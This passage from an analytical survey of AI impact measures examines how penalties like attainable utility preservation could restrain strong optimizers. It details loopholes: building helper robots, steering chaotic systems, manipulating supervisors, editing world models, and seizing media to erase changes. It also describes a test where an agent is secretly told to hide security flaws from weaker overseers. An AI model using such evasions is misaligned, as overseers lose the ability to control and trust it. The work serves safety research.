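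In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents. Two agents with separate tasks share a code repository, and each may edit only its own files. A reviewer is supposed to handle any other changes but is unavailable, so the agents often do each other favors by changing their own files on the other's behalf. Some of these favors break the software of an absent third team, even though a safe alternative always exists. A penalty for harmful favors cut their share of all favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of tasks in which agents helped from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of what earlier edits had broken cut the harmful share about as much, to between 20.7% and 25.5%, and the agents helped more often than before. The penalty covered a harm that the researchers had specified in advance, so the result provides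 little evidence about general measures of impact.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to attainable utility preservation. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between their scores for that action and for a safe fallback action. They also replace the fixed weight with one that changes after every choice:

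new λ = λ + η (ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is 1 if the choice was harmful and 0 if not, α is the share of choices the designers will allow to be harmful, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a harmful choice raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices offset one harmful one, so the weight holds steady when one choice in twenty is harmful.

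Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share of harmful choices cannot exceed α, whatever situations arise. They assume that the fallback is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that someone finds out afterwards whether each choice did harm.

One test of the method used 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each, with different amounts of effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the fix and four random files. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29.0% of the problems and let a flaw through in 55.0% of cases. Always choosing the fallback, which was the least thorough fix, solved 12.0% and let none through. With a 5% target, the method solved 14.3% and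 let flaws through in 5.0% of cases.

The method hit its target accurately, but the overseers added little. Randomly choosing the thorough fix 9% of the time and the fallback otherwise would also let flaws through in 5% of cases and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The calibrated weight controls how often harm gets through, but how much useful work remains depends on whether the overseers can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

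The method did better in a text-based adventure game that tracks ethical violations. With a 15% target, the agent committed violations in 12.7% of steps, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and earned about as much reward. Overman and Bayati caution that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since the penalty's weight rises only after harm has occurred.

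## Whether an impact penalty can restrain a strong optimizer

The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife had few ways around their penalties. A much more capable AI might search for ways around, so the case for restraining one with a penalty rests mostly on argument. An AI with an impact penalty will do useful work without causing a catastrophe if four things are true:

1. Every catastrophe the AI could cause is a large change to the world.
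2. The measure gives every such change a high score.
3. The AI has no cheap way to lower the score and still bring about the change.
4. Some useful work scores low enough to be worth doing.

An impact penalty is attractive because it might work even if the task is badly specified. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a very powerful AI with such a penalty, if told to make paperclips, would make a few more and otherwise leave the world alone, without anyone having to list what it must not do.

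### Catastrophes as large changes

The argument for an impact penalty holds even if some large changes are good. Curing cancer would change a great deal, and a penalty that discourages it makes the system less useful but no less safe. People with different values can still agree on which changes are large. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful.

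Catastrophes that come from stopping are an exception, because whether they count as large changes depends on the baseline. In one of Daniel Filan's test cases, an AI has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running, but has not yet added the safety features. If the AI stops now, the plant will leak radiation. With a stepwise baseline, the leak counts as no change and adding the safety features counts as a large one. With full inaction as the baseline, there would be no plant, so the leak counts as a change.

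### Steering that looks like ordinary disturbance

An impact measure can also give a catastrophe a low score. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realizes it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Compared with that displaced mass, killing every human is a trivial change. Better-chosen classes would handle this case, but not an AI that steers chaotic systems.

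Suppose an AI could steer the weather as precisely as the controller that reads ten digits steers the doubling map. It might predict that its actions would raise the chance of a particular storm from 0.1% to 100%. Overseers who couldn't read the digits would put the chance at 0.1% whatever the AI did. A penalty based on their predictions would be zero, while one based on the AI's predictions would be close to its maximum.

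According to an answer in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, humans cope with butterfly effects by taking responsibility only for what is easy to predict. An impact penalty that likewise ignored hard-to-predict effects might encourage an AI to cause butterfly effects on purpose. The easiest remedy the answer offers is to limit how well the AI can model the effects of its actions, but this would also make the AI less useful.

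Another participant in that discussion preferred to use interpretability tools to detect when the AI is deliberately optimizing for a part of the world it shouldn't care about, such as who will be born in the distant future. This targets the central problem, because a steered storm and an accidental one do the same damage and differ only in the steering. But the participant thought it might require several philosophical advances, including a better account of what optimization is and of what it means for a thought to be about something. The disputes over bottle caps and livers suggest that there is still no settled account of optimization.

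Filan's example of a swing voter's breakfast shows how small acts of steering can add up. If the AI were off, the voter, Charlie, would eat apricots and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, but after eating them would vote for Bob, which would decide the election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count tipping so close an election as high impact, so Filan takes them to favor biscuits, but notes that existing penalties would usually lead the AI to serve apricots.

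A calculation supports Filan's worry about an AI that settles many close calls. Suppose it nudges 100 even contests, raising one party's chance from 50% to 60% in each. The distributional impact on each contest is only 0.1, which a designer might tolerate, but the party's chance of winning more than half of them rises from 46% to 97%. Nudges whose results the AI can't foresee would not favor either party, so Armstrong and Levinstein are right about a single lucky breakfast. Filan's worry still applies to an AI that can predict votes, unless the penalty covers all its decisions together.

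Armstrong suggested a variant in which only this AI can cook a "mega-breakfast", which is better than any existing breakfast and would lead Charlie to vote for a different candidate. Filan leaned toward an ordinary breakfast in this variant, and thought this implied choosing apricots in the original case.

### Helpers that keep the agent's own impact small

A standby backup can accidentally make a strong optimizer's impact look small, and an AI with an impact penalty has a reason to arrange this on purpose. Stuart Armstrong showed how in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), using a robot on a small board. The robot earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much its ability to get a robot onto a red button has changed, which is attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal. The robot can also build a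 second robot from nearby parts.

With a stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero whenever a robot does nothing, because its action and the baseline are then the same. So the robot builds a helper without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs. The simplest version of the measure covers only one turn ahead, so it doesn't capture what the helper can do after the wait. From then on the robot does nothing and incurs no penalty, whatever the helper does. The usual remedy, comparing longer futures in which the robot stays idle, prevents this complete escape but still leaves the helper some freedom.

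Full inaction is a stricter baseline, but the robot can often avoid the penalty under it too by using a helper. Suppose the robot starts 8 steps from the red button, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching it by 10%. The robot's ability to reach the button is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the quickest way to the blue button passes one step from the red one, taking that route raises this ability to 0.9, a change of 0.47. If the robot stays where it is and sends the helper, its ability remains 0.43 and it incurs no penalty.

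This works only if the robot gives up some control. If it could order the helper onto the red button, the helper's reach would count as the robot's own. The helper also must not step on the red button unprompted, because the robot could then get the same result by waiting. So the penalty still limits what the pair does, but no longer limits how much power the helper gains. Penalizing losses as well as gains adds another condition, which Armstrong compares to carrying little cash but always having a bank card.

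Armstrong's results depend on what the penalty counts and which baseline it uses:

| What the penalty counts | Can a helper neutralize it with a stepwise baseline? | Can a helper neutralize it with full inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world itself | yes | no |
| Losses in what the agent could do | yes | no |
| Gains in what the agent could do | yes | mostly |

An impact penalty based on the state of the world works with a full-inaction baseline because it counts changes no matter who makes them. Penalizing only losses, as relative reachability does, also works when the agent uses helpers. But Naiff and Goel point out that a sufficiently powerful agent could change the world a great deal while keeping its ability to reach other states, and so incur little penalty.

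An agent can also lower its score without a second robot by restricting its own options, because these measures depend on what it could do in the future. If the robot on Armstrong's board made itself unable to turn, it could walk straight past the red button without gaining the ability to reach it. In the extreme case, the robot is boxed inside a new machine that will obey it only in circumstances that will never arise, and the new machine is in effect the old robot with fewer restrictions.

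A reader of the post compared helpers to children. If a couple's son breaks a vase, his age helps determine who is responsible, along with much else, and the reader expected any robust measure to need such details about its surroundings. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a red herring. The SafeLife results support his first point for ordinary side effects, but they are little evidence about helpers, because the task was to grow and remove cells, not to build machines.

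### Letting people cause the effect

An AI that isn't held responsible for people's choices could also avoid the penalty by getting people to act for it. Turner pointed out a trade-off in preventing this. If the AI is held responsible for everything that follows, including what people choose to do, it has a reason to be "clingy", which means stopping other people from having effects, as when an agent takes a customer's sushi off the conveyor belt.

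In Turner's example, an AI might light a forest fire, persuade someone else to light it, unintentionally incite someone to light it, or set it off through a butterfly effect. None of these fires would happen without the AI's act, so a comparison with the AI's inaction treats them alike. Turner's more elaborate comparison reruns events with the AI stopping at successive points and lets people respond each time. This solves clinginess, but it assumes that nobody can manipulate the people involved. Turner saw no way to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from an act after which someone happens to break one, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

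Filan has a test for each side of the trade-off. In the first, an AI can make a tasty sandwich, release nanobots that eat the world, or talk people into building the nanobots. Filan reported that all published methods chose the sandwich. In the second, an AI works out one evening that its supervisor will probably ask for something drastic the next day, such as a new ice age, and it could persuade the supervisor overnight to ask it to set the table instead. Filan thought every published method failed this test in its default form, though a reader doubted this for stepwise baselines. Such manipulation might seem welcome if thousands of unreliable customers had the AI, but it would be a serious fault if a government were using it for a project that its citizens had agreed on.

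### Freezing the world, and the option of doing nothing

An AI can also reduce its impact penalty by undoing or preventing changes. An example on Arbital is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. Exempting all of the task's consequences from the penalty would permit too much. If the task is to paint cars pink, the designers want the owners to notice, but they don't want paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves.

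Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that, under a coarse-grained penalty, an AI would exert vast power to cancel its own butterfly effects. Arbital adds that the AI might edit its programmers so that they act as if it had done nothing, spread across galaxies to keep everything else on its expected path, or take control of the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives an exact form to Paul Christiano's reply under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, that such an AI can always do nothing instead. With task reward u, impact R and weight μ, the AI prefers a plan a to doing nothing, written ∅, only if

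u(a) − μR(a) ≥ u(∅) − μR(∅).

If u lies between 0 and 1, then

μR(a) ≤ μR(∅) + 1.

The AI never takes an action whose penalty is more than 1 above the penalty for doing nothing. So if doing nothing has no penalty and taking over the world has a penalty above 1, the AI won't take over the world.

The reply therefore assumes that doing nothing has a low penalty. Suppose the baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on, and news of the AI has already changed so much that the penalty for doing nothing is 5. Seizing the world's media and erasing the news might reduce the penalty to 2. The AI would then prefer this plan to doing nothing, even with no reward for its task. A stepwise baseline rules this out because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, but it does not restrain helpers. A full inaction baseline restrains them better, but once the AI has had a large effect, doing nothing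 no longer has a penalty of zero.

Christiano's answer also works only if the impact measure gives a takeover a high score. He acknowledged that defining the penalty by the AI's own beliefs causes serious problems, because designers have to access those beliefs and keep the system stable. Naiff and Goel note that the AI would have a reason to alter its model of the world so that its plans appeared harmless. They think this incentive is stronger than the usual one to tamper with a reward signal, because a false estimate of impact would help the AI achieve its goals in the real world.

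Finally, unlikely disasters must not dominate the calculation. If doing nothing leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of a trillion, the expected penalty is 1,000, and the AI has a reason to devote enormous effort to reducing that chance. Arbital describes a penalty proposed on a whiteboard, a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero. An AI with that penalty would have put all its effort into making tiny probabilities even smaller. Capping the penalty at, say, 10 prevents this, and a penalty of 10 still outweighs any reward. But if doing nothing already incurs the full 10, the AI gets no additional penalty for further damage.

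Christiano's reply shows that Yudkowsky's outcome is not inevitable. To rely on this reply, a designer has to keep the score for doing nothing near zero for as long as the AI runs, and existing baselines that do this introduce other loopholes.

### How much useful work survives

A penalty with a large enough weight μ keeps any AI harmless by keeping it idle. The obvious procedure is to start with a very large weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower it a million times with no result, then skip the useful range and reach a dangerous one on the next step. There may be no useful range. The mere fact that people saw the AI do something could affect economic policy and the future of AI, and an AI that foresaw this would have to choose between no impact and a large one.

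Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the effect that people want from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the operators announce that it did. The penalty then compares only the worlds in which they make this announcement. The AI can raise the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1, which is about 10 bits of optimization power, as long as the world otherwise looks like one in which a random pick got lucky. They call this a probability pump.

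This is the most promising of their proposals because it allows strong steering toward one named target and penalizes other effects. It works best when success is easy to recognize and could have come about without the AI. It is less suited to finding a cure for a disease that has defeated every researcher, since that is much less likely to happen by chance. They also describe a simpler version that exempts the contents of the AI's message from the penalty, but they warn that the message could then be very dangerous.

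Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted in 2019 that an impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI be useful. Shah thought impact measures clearly aimed for the first two but usually did little to keep the AI useful. The evidence since then is mixed. In SafeLife, the penalty sometimes didn't reduce agents' reward, but in the tests by Choudhury and colleagues, the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by exactly as much as the rate of favors.

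Another answer in the 2019 discussion was that attainable utility preservation aims to prevent only catastrophes, not every harmful side effect. If so, an AI that was safe only because of this method would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of catastrophe, where lesser damage might be worth accepting.

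### One safeguard among several

Turner had started that discussion after Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research. Habryka supported the grant but, according to *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment.

One respondent supported this view by comparing the task to splitting a problem into two smaller ones, which helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. They thought impact measures would probably be part of a solution to alignment, but designing a good one seemed to require much of the rest of the solution. Another suspected that a good measure would need about as much human input as teaching an AI human values, and an AI that had learned those values wouldn't need the penalty.

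Naiff and Goel think learning what counts as impact is easier than learning what is good, because a mistake toward caution only makes the AI less useful. Designers can also settle disagreements by counting an act as impactful if anyone considers it so, and they can use rough stand-ins for what people care about. Few people value the Moon for its own sake, but a measure sensitive to its disappearance would also detect changes to much that does matter. These are good reasons to expect an easier problem, but it would become harder if the AI searched for gaps in the stand-ins.

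In another answer in the discussion, a respondent preferred *mild optimization*, a family of designs that keep an AI from pushing any score to its extreme. The respondent reasoned that an AI with an impact penalty still applies its full strength to a score that may be slightly wrong, and may find another loophole when one is closed. If the penalty itself is slightly wrong, it could make the AI more dangerous, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. The respondent conceded that a mild optimizer might negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact AI would work to avoid.

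In defense of impact penalties, the post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* points out that they were never meant to be a complete solution, and suggests that some critics expect them to do things they weren't designed to do.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate scores, for deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The impact score extends attainable utility preservation to an AI that can't observe everything. The scores are weighted so that no gain on a lower-ranked score can outweigh a loss on a higher one, so the AI can't make up for a larger impact by doing its task better.

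Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates any of the safety properties, even if it creates copies of itself and has learned the scores imperfectly. This addresses some of the worry about helpers. However, the proof assumes a small mean-squared error in each learned score, and an average can be small even when a few cases are badly wrong. The guarantee's value for a strong optimizer depends on whether the average covers the cases the optimizer would seek out. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an AI modified by an attacker will ever violate these properties, though checking over a limited period is possible.

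Osogami proposes limiting how long agents may act without a human. He thinks research on impact measures could help reduce even existential risks, but he also wants safeguards that require less knowledge of the AI and its surroundings. Overman and Bayati present their penalty as a way for weaker overseers to supervise a stronger agent, not as a substitute for giving the agent good goals.

Turner later took a similar position. Impact measures might make small deployments safer. For example, a warehouse robot with a flawed goal might wander off to a distant corner instead of smashing furniture, so people could correct the mistake and try again. But Turner was not optimistic about using impact measures for AI powerful enough to transform the world.

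Arbital suggests a more modest use of an impact measure, without a penalty. The AI would list a plan's effects in order of size and ask its operators about the largest. The operators could then approve a cure for cancer and reject a poisoned reservoir without anyone having specified the difference in advance, and there would be no penalty weight to tune. The measure would still have to give large effects high scores, and an AI that expected its operators to reject a plan would still have a reason to make the plan's effects look small.
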